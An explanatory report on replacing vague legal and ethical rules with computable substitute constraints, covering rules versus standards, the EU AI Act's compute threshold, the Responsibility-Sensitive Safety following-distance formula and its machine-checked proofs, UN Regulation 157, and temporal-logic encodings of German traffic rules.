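# Replacing complex legal and ethical rules with simpler computable constraints

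## What it means to replace a rule with a constraint

Many legal and ethical rules use terms that a computer cannot evaluate. A legislature may want only responsible people to drive, but no instrument measures responsibility, and judging each applicant individually would be slow and inconsistent. So the legislature sets a minimum age, such as sixteen, which a clerk or a program can check against a date of birth. Similarly, when a law demands reasonable care, anonymous data or fair treatment, engineers who build automated systems write a simpler condition that software can compute and design the system to meet it.

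In this report, the target rule is the original rule, and the substitute constraint is the condition that engineers build to in its place. The two rarely match exactly. For example, a minimum driving age excludes some fifteen-year-olds who would drive carefully and allows some forty-year-olds who don't. Anyone who proposes a substitute therefore has to show how far it departs from the target rule, and in which direction.

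### Why some rules resist proof

Some rules are hard to turn into computable constraints because of their wording. Lawyers call terms such as "reasonableness" or "good faith" open-textured because applying them to a new case takes judgement that a definition cannot supply in advance. Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, traces this vagueness to two sources. Legislators sometimes leave a text ambiguous to avoid committing themselves to an outcome, and any text that must cover future cases has to stay general. Precise definitions do not always prevent disputes. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, examined a provision of the EU's rules on drivers' hours that a digital tachograph, a recording device in the vehicle, has to compute. The regulation defines terms like "driving time", which seem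 unambiguous, but calculating compliance by tachograph has still led to court cases in Spain, France and Germany.

In other cases, the rule's wording is clear enough, but the facts needed to apply it are unavailable. Responsible driving depends partly on how a driver will behave in the future. An intention to deceive is a private mental state. Whether a data set is anonymous depends on what strangers already know about the people in it.

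A rule can also take too long to compute, even when it is clear and all the facts are known. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. A diner who picks every ingredient that tastes good by itself needs one check per ingredient, so the work grows in proportion to the number of ingredients. But ingredients interact. Sun-dried tomato and pineapple may each score above 9 out of 10 and taste vile together. To find the best combination, the diner has to consider all of them, and n ingredients make 2^n − 1 salads. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years to consider at one per second, and each further ingredient doubles the work. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the time to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the input.

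Actions interact, as ingredients do. Stenseke examines problems from consequentialism (which judges acts by their outcomes), deontology (by duties) and virtue ethics (by character), finds most of them intractable, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The analysis concerns worst cases, and the difficulty is greatest for a machine that must satisfy its ideal optimally, so finding good enough answers may still be feasible. Picking ingredients one at a time is one way to find such answers, and it works well as long as the ingredients do not interact much.

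Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, give a formal account of what shortcuts of this kind lose. They treat everyone whom an action affects as a point in a network and write U(s₀), U(s₁) and so on for total welfare at each step in time. The true value of a course of action α is then

M*(α) = U(s₀) + γU(s₁) + γ²U(s₂) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. No finite agent can evaluate this for every person and every future step, so a real agent lumps people into groups, which it must then treat alike, and stops looking after H steps. The expected loss from using the cruder sum is what Kanwal and colleagues call "moral regret". If welfare at each step has a fixed ceiling, γ is 0.9 and the agent stops after step 20, the discarded steps can hold at most about 11 per cent of the largest possible total. The loss from lumping people together depends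 on how much they differ, and no discount factor shrinks it. As a practical measure moral regret has an obvious weakness, since calculating it takes the very ideal that nobody can compute, along with agreement about U. It is better read as a definition of the loss.

### Standards and bright-line rules

Legal theorists faced the choice between standards and bright-line rules long before engineers did. A standard is a rule stated in terms that need judgement in each case, such as "reasonable care". A bright-line rule uses terms that anyone can check without judgement. For a police officer, an instruction to "ensure safe driving" is a standard, while an instruction to ticket everyone driving above 55 miles per hour is a bright-line rule.

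*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two by cost. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because people have to interpret them before acting and courts have to interpret them again afterwards. People are also more likely to do what the law wants when they can find out cheaply what that is. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the number of decisions. If a rule costs a million euros to work out and saves two euros each time someone applies it, it pays for itself after 500,000 decisions. A program that makes the same decision many times a day reaches that number quickly.

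Kaplow also separates two often confused questions: whether lawmakers set the content of a law before people act or leave it to courts afterwards, and how detailed that content is. Lawmakers can make a law as detailed as they like in advance, and much of the crudeness that people blame on rules comes from their simplicity. An engineer can therefore often improve a substitute that makes too many errors by adding conditions, though these take more work to write and check.

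*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes two kinds of error, over-inclusion and under-inclusion, in rules that generalise from a background justification. A restaurant posts "No dogs allowed" because dogs tend to annoy diners. The rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it lets in bears and pigs. Even a rule that seems to fit its justification perfectly can give the wrong result in circumstances its drafters didn't imagine.

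On Schauer's account, a generalisation is a rule if people follow it even where it gives the wrong answer according to its own justification. He calls such a generalisation entrenched. The alternative is to treat it as a rule of thumb and follow the justification whenever the two conflict. Schauer places these attitudes at the ends of a continuum, and most human officials work somewhere in between. Software that tests only the substitute constraint is at the entrenched end, so it will exclude the guide dog every time unless someone has written in an exception.

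Schauer observes that narrowing a no-dogs rule to let in a guide dog seems to take less authority than widening it to keep out pigs. He warns that this impression depends on a particular view of which official mistakes are worse. Engineers face a similar question whenever they decide who may add an exception and who may add a prohibition.

### Sufficient and necessary substitutes

The two kinds of error can be described with sets. Call each action open to a system, together with its circumstances, a case. Let L be the set of cases that the target rule allows and S the set that the substitute constraint allows. Let A be the set of cases in which the operating assumptions hold. These assumptions are the facts about the world that the substitute relies on. For instance, a limit of 55 miles per hour keeps traffic safe only if the road is reasonably dry and the brakes work.

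A substitute is sufficient when, given the assumptions, everything it allows is lawful (S ∩ A ⊆ L). A formula for following distance is meant to be sufficient for the duty of care in driving. A substitute is only a necessary condition when, under the same assumptions, it allows everything lawful (L ∩ A ⊆ S). Failing it then shows a breach, but passing it does not show compliance. Neither guarantee holds outside A, though the software may still report no problem.

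Over-restriction is the set of lawful actions that the substitute forbids (the part of L outside S). Under-restriction is the set of unlawful actions that it allows (the part of S outside L). A sufficient substitute has no under-restriction while its assumptions hold, but it can have any amount of over-restriction. For example, a car that never leaves the garage satisfies every speed limit. A proof of sufficiency is therefore of little use without some account of what the system can still do.

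Suppose a system has 1,000 possible actions, 800 of them lawful. One substitute constraint allows 600 actions, all lawful. Another allows 790, 10 of them unlawful.

| | Lawful, allowed | Lawful, forbidden | Unlawful, allowed | Unlawful, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First substitute | 600 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Second substitute | 780 | 20 | 10 | 190 |

The first substitute is a sufficient condition for lawfulness, but it rejects a quarter of all lawful actions. The second is neither sufficient nor necessary, because it allows some unlawful actions and rejects some lawful ones, yet it makes only 30 errors, compared with 200 for the first. A third test that allowed 850 actions, including all 800 lawful ones, would be a necessary condition. The 150 actions that failed it would all be unlawful, though 50 unlawful actions would still pass.

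Which of the first two substitutes is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let b be the loss from forbidding one lawful action and h the harm from allowing one unlawful action, and suppose that each action is equally likely to come up. The total loss is 200b for the first substitute and 20b + 10h for the second, so the first is better when h is more than 18 times b. An operator would want the first substitute where a breach kills someone or cannot be undone, and the second where a breach is minor and money can repair it. The assumption of equal likelihood fails if someone gains by finding the ten unlawful actions that pass, because those ten will then come up far more often than one time in a hundred.

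The operator can also combine the two substitutes. If everything that passes the first also passes the second, 190 actions pass only the second, and 10 of these are unlawful. The system can perform the 600 safe actions by itself and send the 190 doubtful ones to a person. This keeps the guarantee that every automatic action is lawful, and it recovers most of the lost freedom if the person has the time and knowledge to judge the rest.

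### The argument that every substitute needs

Nobody can prove S ∩ A ⊆ L directly when L rests on a phrase like "reasonable care", because a proof needs a mathematical statement at both ends. Someone first has to write a formal interpretation, which states mathematically what the target rule requires. The case for a substitute then has three links:

1. The formal interpretation is an acceptable reading of the target rule. This is a legal or ethical judgement.
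2. Whatever satisfies the substitute constraint also satisfies the formal interpretation, given the operating assumptions. This calls for a proof, or failing that an estimate of how often the implication breaks down.
3. The system as built satisfies the substitute constraint. Engineers call this step verification.

Validation is the wider task of showing that the constraint captures the target rule and its purpose. It covers the first two links and more, and much of it lies outside engineering. Sileno makes the same division in asking what could have gone wrong when a machine draws a logically valid conclusion from coded law. The programmers may have left out a relevant fact or rule, they may have formalised the law wrongly, or the reasoning software may be faulty. He notes that only the last is a properly technical matter.

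Feigenbaum and Weitzner (2025), in *SoK*, summarise a case in which researchers supplied the first two links. EU data-protection law requires anonymous data to prevent "singling out", but does not define the phrase precisely. The computer scientists Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim wrote a mathematical definition, then proved that one family of methods for releasing data always prevents singling out in that sense and that another family need not. An EU advisory body had earlier claimed that the second family removed the risk. The proofs gave regulators a reason to revisit that claim, but only to the extent that they accept the definition. If a court read the phrase differently, the theorems would still be true but would have no legal effect.

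Sileno is more pessimistic about the first link. He holds that nobody can ever be sure of a formalisation, since people disagree about what the law or ethics at issue requires, and policymakers will seldom spell out their purposes in full. This is a strong argument against treating coded law as final, but a weaker one against using substitutes at all, because human lawyers are also uncertain about vague rules and act on the best accepted reading. Sileno's own remedy fits this view, since he wants systems in which people can appeal against an automated decision and courts can overrule it.

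### Substitutes that the law writes for itself

Legislators can establish the first link by law. A safe harbour is a simple condition that the law accepts as compliance with a vaguer rule, as US health-privacy law does with its list of identifiers to remove from patient records. Whoever meets the condition has complied, even if a judge applying the vaguer rule might have disagreed. A rebuttable presumption is weaker because it makes the simple condition the default answer but lets the other side bring evidence against it.

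The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI models on those that carry "systemic risk". A model can fall into this class by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, 2025). Because this is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary arithmetic steps (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, consolidated text of July 2026). Developers can tell early whether they will cross this threshold because they reserve computing power long before training starts (preamble to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). A developer above the threshold may still argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic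 risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 52*).

Falling below the threshold does not exempt a model, because the Commission may still designate it by its own decision. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) urges the Commission to consider doing so for ESM3, a model of proteins whose training took about 10^24 operations. The threshold also rests on assumptions that can become outdated. It is a fixed number, while the computation behind leading models has doubled roughly every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The Commission can amend the figure, but the Act contains no formula for doing so. As *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, the threshold does not count the computation a model uses after training, when it answers questions. Regulators also rely on figures that developers report themselves.

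The Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025, is closer to a safe harbour. Developers can use it to demonstrate compliance until formal technical standards exist (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*).

### Compliance and purpose

A safe harbour lets people be certain that they have complied, but complying does not guarantee that they achieve the rule's purpose. At a restaurant with a "no dogs" sign, a guest who brings a pig obeys the rule but defeats its purpose, while a guest with a guide dog breaks the rule and harms nobody. The rule is a generalisation from its purpose, and the constraint that replaces it generalises again from the rule. A system can therefore match the rule exactly and still fail in every case where the rule does not serve its purpose.

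A rule can also be followed to the letter after it has stopped serving its purpose well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists ways a developer might stay under a compute threshold, including distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The presumption tied to the threshold does not cover the smaller model, but if that model is as capable as those above the threshold, the danger that worried legislators remains.

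Checking the purpose directly is hard because purposes come in layers. The minimum driving age is meant to ensure that only responsible people drive, which serves a further aim such as reducing deaths on the road. Schauer notes that a decision-maker who looks through every layer ends up weighing everything at once, which is the task the rule was supposed to spare them. Somebody has to choose which layer to test, and that choice determines what evidence is needed. A birth certificate shows whether a driver has complied with the age limit, but finding out whether the limit has made the roads safer requires accident records from before and after the change or from places with different limits.

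## Reasonable care on the road: the safe-distance formula

Tort law, which decides when people must pay for harm they cause, requires drivers to take reasonable care. This duty of care is a standard, whose requirements courts decide case by case as driving habits change. It cannot require drivers to rule out every accident. On a three-lane motorway, a driver with vehicles on all sides can do nothing if one of them swerves into the car, and the only way to avoid such positions is not to drive. Careful drivers therefore prepare for the mistakes that others might reasonably make and disregard the rest.

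Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put this idea into mathematics. The three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and they called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It starts from five common-sense rules:

1. Don't hit the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
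3. Don't take the right of way, but wait until others give it.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing another.

The third rule means that a driver with priority still has to brake for someone who fails to give way.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set three aims for the mathematical version of the duty of care. It should agree with how people interpret that duty, it should be useful, so that a car can obey it and still keep up with traffic, and engineers should be able to verify efficiently that a car obeys it. The second aim rules out some readings that sound very careful. If "careful" meant never making another driver slow down, a car would have to wait for a very large gap before changing lanes, and it would block the road while it waited.

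The first aim, soundness, is easy to confuse with sufficiency. Mathematicians can prove sufficiency once they have a formal interpretation of the duty, whereas soundness concerns whether that interpretation is a fair reading of it. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* defines soundness more narrowly as the requirement that RSS never clear the automated car of blame where human judgement would blame it. To support this, the company applied RSS to 37 types of crash situation that, according to the US road-safety agency NHTSA, cover about 99.4 per cent of crashes involving light vehicles. However, Mobileye made the comparisons itself, and people probably agree about blame in most common types of crash, so cases where blame is doubtful would be a harder test.

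### Deriving the distance

The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. Here the formal interpretation of reasonable care is that the rear car never hits the front car if the front car brakes no harder than a stated limit. The substitute constraint is a minimum gap, plus a rule for what to do when the gap becomes too small.

To find the minimum gap, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine the worst case that a careful driver should prepare for. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the limit allows. The rear car takes time to respond and happens to be accelerating in the meantime. It then brakes, but only at a rate that it can guarantee. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/2b before it stops, so the minimum gap is

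d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

or zero if this comes out negative. In this formula, v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's highest acceleration, b_r is the braking that the rear car guarantees and b_f is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

Suppose two cars are both travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² and brakes at no less than 4 m/s². The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

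| Term | What it measures | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| 25 × 0.5 | Distance covered before the rear car responds | 12.50 |
| ½ × 2 × 0.5² | Extra distance because it accelerates meanwhile | 0.25 |
| 26² / (2 × 4) | Distance it needs to stop from the higher speed | 84.50 |
| 25² / (2 × 8) | Front car's stopping distance, subtracted | −39.06 |
| **Minimum gap** | | **58.19** |

The calculation compares only where the two cars stop. This is enough because b_r is smaller than b_f, so once the front car is slower, it stays slower until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end.

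Existing emergency-braking systems use a simpler measure, the time to collision, which divides the gap by the difference in speed. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, show that this can fail badly as a measure of care. If one car at 10 m/s follows another at 9.99 m/s with a gap of 3 cm, the time to collision is three seconds, so a system that brakes at two seconds would do nothing. The RSS formula avoids this error because it accounts for the possibility that the front car brakes.

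### How the parameters trade safety against traffic flow

For the rear car to be safe whatever happens ahead, the formula would have to assume that the front car can stop instantly. The subtracted term would then disappear, and the minimum gap would rise to about 97 m. The table below shows the effect of this and other changes at 25 m/s. The last column assumes that every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

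| Change to the example | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 m | 1,420 |
| Front car can stop at once | 97 m | 880 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 66 m | 1,270 |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 78 m | 1,080 |
| Rear car guarantees 6 m/s² | 30 m | 2,570 |
| Wet road halves both cars' braking | 104 m | 830 |

A higher limit for the front car's braking makes the guarantee hold in more situations, but fewer cars fit on the road. The rear car's braking parameter, by contrast, is a promise about equipment the manufacturer controls. Raising it shortens the gap but makes stops harsher, and the promise has to hold on worn tyres too.

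Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the formula's values, because these define what a driver may assume about other road users. Choosing them still requires much of the judgement needed to decide what is "reasonable". The formula is an improvement in one respect, because people can debate a specific value, such as a braking limit of 8 m/s², before an accident.

One way to choose the numbers is to measure how people drive. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes values from a 2020 study by Xu, Wang and Wu, who calibrated RSS with recordings of everyday driving. These values match the example above except for a response time of 0.3 seconds, which reduces the gap to about 50 m. But the duty of care concerns how people ought to drive. If the recorded drivers followed too closely, values fitted to their driving will make the gap too short.

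The response time can also vary while a car is driving. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, consider cars that send some of their computing to a remote server. The wireless link makes the car slower to respond, and in the example above an extra half second adds about 20 m to the safe distance. While the server is in use, their method checks the gap against the safe distance for the longer response time. If the gap falls below that distance, the car gets its on-board software ready and switches to it before the gap becomes too small for the on-board software as well. They tested this in simulation and in a real car.

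### Why the car never hits the one ahead

RSS sets a minimum gap and also specifies what the rear car must do when the gap falls below it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this situation dangerous and the required behavior a proper response. For the first ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than a. It must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too small, it must stay stopped.

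The proof that such a car never hits the car ahead is an induction, which shows that each safe moment leads to another:

1. The car sets off only when the gap is safe, so its journey begins at a safe moment.
2. After any safe moment, the gap may stay safe for good. No collision can then happen, because the gap would have to become dangerous before it reached zero.
3. Otherwise the gap at some point shrinks to the minimum, and the proper response begins. The formula leaves enough room for the worst case, so the car regains a safe gap or stops before it can hit anything.
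4. If it regains a safe gap, that is a new safe moment. If it stops, it sets off again only when the gap is safe, which is also a new safe moment. The argument then repeats from step 2.

This structure makes verification efficient. The check uses only present positions and speeds, so the software does not have to simulate everything other drivers might do. It calculates the highest acceleration allowed by each surrounding car separately and applies the lowest of these limits, so the work grows in proportion to the number of cars. A small change to the rules, such as also requiring a car to speed up whenever someone approaches fast from behind, could remove this efficiency. The car might then have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another, so the software would have to consider all the cars together.

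The proof rests on several operating assumptions:

- The front car never brakes harder than b_f and never reverses.
- The rear car begins to brake within ρ seconds and can always achieve b_r.
- The rear car does not accelerate faster than a while it is responding.
- The front car's assumed braking limit is higher than the braking that the rear car guarantees.
- The rear car measures the gap and both speeds correctly.
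- No third vehicle enters the lane between the two cars.

When an assumption fails, the formula no longer guarantees that the rear car will avoid a crash. For example, if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car with its 58 m gap could hit it at about 28 km/h in the worst case. The rear car may still stop in time if it responds sooner or brakes harder than the formula assumes.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the definitions to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden areas. When cars can move sideways, a situation is dangerous only if the gaps along the lane and across it are both too small. They conclude that there would be no accidents if everybody obeyed RSS and its assumptions held. Their 2018 paper notes that this conclusion does not cover hardware failures, sensing errors, software bugs or acts of God. They estimate that RSS could eliminate at least 99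 per cent of accidents, based on a supposition that such failures would occur in fewer than one in a hundred dangerous situations, not on road measurements.

Engineers still have to show that a real car obeys the constraint, which is hard when machine learning plans its route and speed. Hasuo recommends letting a complex controller drive as long as the gap is safe. When the gap is about to become too small, a monitor hands control to a much simpler program that carries out the proper response. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor and the simple program. This setup protects the car only in situations for which somebody has written and proved an RSS rule. Hasuo points out that each type of situation needs its own proof and that there are a great many types.

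### Checking the proof by machine

People make mistakes in proofs, especially ones with many cases, so Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, rebuilt the argument in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In their model, the cars' positions and speeds follow the laws of motion. The controller may choose any acceleration within its limits while the gap is safe and must make the proper response otherwise. The proof shows that no sequence of permitted choices ends in a collision. It depends on the fact that, at every moment of the drive, the rear car would stop behind the front car if both braked.

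They also proved that the minimum gap is as short as it can be. If the cars start even slightly closer together, the worst case ends in a crash. A safe gap shorter than 58 m therefore requires changing an assumption. Hasuo mentions one such change, an extension of RSS that permits smaller gaps by letting the car swerve as well as brake.

Strauss and Mitsch proved the same two results for cars approaching each other head-on, where both must brake and the formula adds their stopping distances. They left sideways movement for later work. A car has to stop before it reverses direction along the lane, but it can change sideways direction without stopping, so the existing proofs are not easily extended to sideways movement. Their proofs therefore do not cover reckless cutting in, the subject of the second common-sense rule.

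A proof about a model applies to a program only if someone shows that the program follows the model. Strauss and Mitsch narrowed their general controller to a specific one and proved that it does only what the general controller could do. They then translated it into Python using rules they had proved to preserve safety. For simplicity, the proof of these rules treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact.

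Strauss and Mitsch also ran simulations, mainly to find faults in controllers that had no proof. In one, the rear car had a faulty, unverified controller that kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun the proper response, and the car hit the one ahead. A monitor derived from the formal model had raised the alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash. In another simulation, they increased the response time for two cars approaching each other from one second to six, and the cars stopped much further apart. Such simulations help engineers choose parameters, which the proof leaves open.

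### Objections to RSS as a reading of reasonable care

The machine-checked proof covers collisions but not responsibility, the subject of the duty of care. Hasuo proves that the proper response avoids a collision, but argues only informally that it satisfies the five common-sense rules, because nobody has defined those rules mathematically. He also concludes that a vehicle which respects the rules is not legally responsible for an accident, but that is for courts to decide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the norms behind the duty as fluid and open to change by later judgments. Regulators could follow such changes by adjusting the parameters if courts changed their minds about distances or response times, but not if they changed what kind of conduct counts as careful.

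RSS can also divide blame differently from ordinary judgement. Suppose one driver fails to give way at a junction and another, who has priority, could have stopped but does not. Under RSS, all the responsibility may fall on the driver with priority. Mobileye concedes that people would often blame the first driver as well, but replies that the discrepancy cannot excuse its own car, because a car following RSS never takes the right of way. This is a good answer for an engineer designing a single car, but a weaker one if RSS is used to determine liability after a collision, another use that Hasuo describes, because the driver who failed to give way would escape blame.

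Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, raise a more basic objection to checking cars in pairs. If a car brakes repeatedly, the driver behind may have to do the same, and a third driver may run into the second. RSS allows the first car to behave this way because it makes each car responsible only for collisions between itself and others. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translate some of the rules into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In the logic they use, an agent who could refrain from bringing about an accident but does not has brought it about. They conclude that RSS permits cars to facilitate accidents between others.

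Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a careful car should compensate for reasonable mistakes by others, and following too closely is an ordinary mistake. This weakens the defense that the third driver must have been following too closely, since the crash would not happen if everyone kept the RSS distance. Checking cars in pairs saves work but, like choosing salad ingredients one at a time, goes wrong when interactions matter. The 2018 paper partly addresses this by replacing sudden braking with earlier braking that builds up gradually, which is less likely to surprise the driver behind. This reduces the danger to third parties but does not make the car responsible for them.

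The same exercise showed how much the informal rules leave out. If drivers may only wait for the right of way and never take it, everyone at a junction could wait forever, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas had to add an obligation on the group to let somebody go. An early version of their formula went too far the other way, giving a skidding car that could not stop a duty to make everyone else give way. They judged the fourth and fifth rules too vague to formalise, although the fifth is the one that mentions causing another accident.

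### The reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, which sets international requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, applies the same standard by comparing the system with an imaginary careful and competent driver. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*. After a simulated collision, the tester replays the encounter with the other vehicle moving exactly as before, but replaces the automated system with a mathematical model of the careful driver. The collision counts against the system if the model driver avoids it, but not if the model driver also crashes.

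The regulation prescribes a version of the formula called the Fuzzy Safety Model, which rates danger on a scale from 0 to 1. The modelled driver reacts after 0.75 seconds, brakes comfortably at up to 4 m/s² and in an emergency at up to 6 m/s², and expects the other vehicle to brake at no more than 7 m/s². The model calculates two scores. The first measures whether the driver could still stop in time if the vehicle ahead braked hard, and it sets the braking between 0 and 4 m/s². The second measures whether a collision is imminent under current conditions, and it raises the braking from 4 towards 6 m/s². The model also includes the time the brakes take to reach full force.

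The fuzzy driver can brake more gently than RSS requires. Suppose a car at 20 m/s moves into the lane ahead of another travelling at 25 m/s. With the parameters of the earlier example, the RSS minimum gap is about 72 m, and the fuzzy driver begins to brake at almost the same distance. It brakes at only 2 m/s² at 58 m and reaches 4 m/s² at about 44 m. Under RSS, a car below its minimum gap must brake at 4 m/s² or more as soon as its response time ends.

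The two approaches also treat fault differently. Under RSS, a car that cuts in when the gap is already too small is responsible, and the car behind is expected to make only a moderate effort to avoid a crash. Under the regulation, the test is only whether a competent driver would have coped with the danger, regardless of who created it. However, the regulation's reference driver comes with no proof that it avoids collisions, and it does crash in some cases.

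Xiao and colleagues measured how often the choice of model changes the verdict. They wrote a program that steers a simulated vehicle into collisions with an automated car, collected 408 of them, and replayed them with the fuzzy driver, the Japanese car industry's model of a competent driver, and RSS.

| | Collisions that the model avoids |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 88.7% |
| Japanese driver model | 79.7% |
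| RSS | 97.1% |
| All three | 73.8% |
| None of the three | 2.2% |

In the remaining 24 per cent of collisions, whether the automated car was at fault depends on which model the tester uses. RSS is the strictest standard here because it avoids the most collisions, so the automated car is found at fault most often under it. The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, because the program was designed to produce collisions that a careful driver could avoid. At roundabouts, the fuzzy driver avoided only 57.5 per cent of collisions and RSS 70.7 per cent. All three models can brake but not steer in these replays, so a human driver might have steered around some of the collisions they failed to avoid.

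The models also differ in legal standing. Regulation 157 prescribes the fuzzy driver and its parameters, so regulators have already accepted it as an interpretation of careful driving for approving lane-keeping systems. The regulation does not give RSS this status, though Hasuo reported in 2022 that its supporters were promoting it in work on technical standards, notably IEEE 2846. Recent research reflects this difference. Xiao and colleagues judge collisions mainly by the regulation's model and use RSS as a cross-check, while Dehler and colleagues build RSS into the car as a check during driving. The regulation's model covers only conflicts along the lane. Rules for automated cars that turn at crossings or meet pedestrians and cyclists will need other reference drivers, and someone will have to decide what a careful driver does in those situations.

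## Traffic codes: written rules with exceptions and priorities

Drivers must also obey a written traffic code, with rules on speed, distance, overtaking and priority. Germany's code, the Straßenverkehrsordnung (StVO), fills in the details of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that many countries have ratified. A written code gives engineers a text to translate, but the text contains vague terms such as "sufficient distance", many exceptions and some pairs of rules that a driver cannot obey at the same time.

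*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two bodies of law that govern cars. Rules for manufacturers, such as the EU directive on braking devices, are precise and fairly easy to formalize. Rules for drivers are open-textured, and applying them takes knowledge of the social world as well as the physical one. The maker of a self-driving car has to build software that obeys the rules for drivers, which legislators wrote for human readers.

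Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, divide the work of translating traffic rules into computable form into two jobs. Codification expresses a rule's structure in logic but leaves terms like "safe distance" undefined. Concretisation, which they regard as the harder job, then defines each term in a way that a computer can measure.

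### Temporal logic

Ordinary logic combines true or false statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Traffic rules also depend on order and timing, so researchers mostly write them in temporal logic, which adds operators for time. A formula in temporal logic is true or false of a trace, a record of which basic statements hold at each moment. Here is a trace of a car approaching a traffic light:

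| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light is red | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Car is standing still | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The main operators, applied to a statement p, are:

- **Always**, written G(p): p holds now and at every later moment of the trace.
- **Eventually**, written F(p): p holds now or at some later moment.
- **Within t seconds**, written F[0,t](p): p holds at some moment between now and t seconds from now.
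- **Once in the last t seconds**, written O[0,t](p): p held at some moment in that period.
- **Previously**, written P(p): p held one step ago.

The formula "always, if the light is red, the car stands still within 2 seconds" is true of this trace. The light is red at seconds 0, 1 and 2, and the car is standing still by second 2, which is within the limit each time. At seconds 3 and 4 the light is not red, so the requirement to stop does not apply. With a limit of 1 second the formula would be false, because at second 0 the car is still more than a second from stopping.

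Linear temporal logic can express "always" and "eventually" but not specific times. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, written in brackets. Because traffic recordings are finite, "eventually" is false if the event has not happened by the end of the recording, even if it would have happened a second later.

### Translating one rule: safe distance after a cut-in

The StVO requires a driver behind another vehicle to keep, "as a rule", enough distance to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly slows down or stops. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated this and eight other rules for German motorways. They belong to Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, which has produced much of the work in this field. Their method has four steps:

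1. Collect the relevant passages from the traffic code, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and legal commentary.
2. Combine them into a precise statement in ordinary language, which lawyers can check.
3. Define a measurable test, called a predicate, for each term.
4. Join the predicates into a formula.

The sentence in the code does not mention cut-ins. Read literally, it would put a driver in breach whenever somebody else squeezed in ahead. The precise statement therefore adds an exception: if another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the driver must restore a safe gap within a set time from the start of the cut-in. With a limit of three seconds, the formula is

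G( same lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s](cut-in ∧ P(¬cut-in)) → safe gap )

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". The part "cut-in ∧ P(¬cut-in)" picks out the moment a cut-in begins, when the other car is cutting in but was not doing so one step earlier. The operator O looks back three seconds for such a moment. The whole formula then reads: always, if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not begin to cut in during the last three seconds, the gap must be safe. If a car begins to cut in at second 1 of a drive with one reading per second, the duty lapses until second 4 and applies again at second 5.

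| Term | What replaced it | Who chose the number |
|---|---|---|
| "As a rule" | The operator "always" | No number |
| Behind another vehicle | The two vehicles share a lane, and the rear bumper of one is ahead of the other's front bumper | No number |
| Cuts in | The other vehicle occupies more than one lane, including the driver's, and points towards the driver's lane | No number |
| Time to restore the gap | 3 seconds | The researchers |
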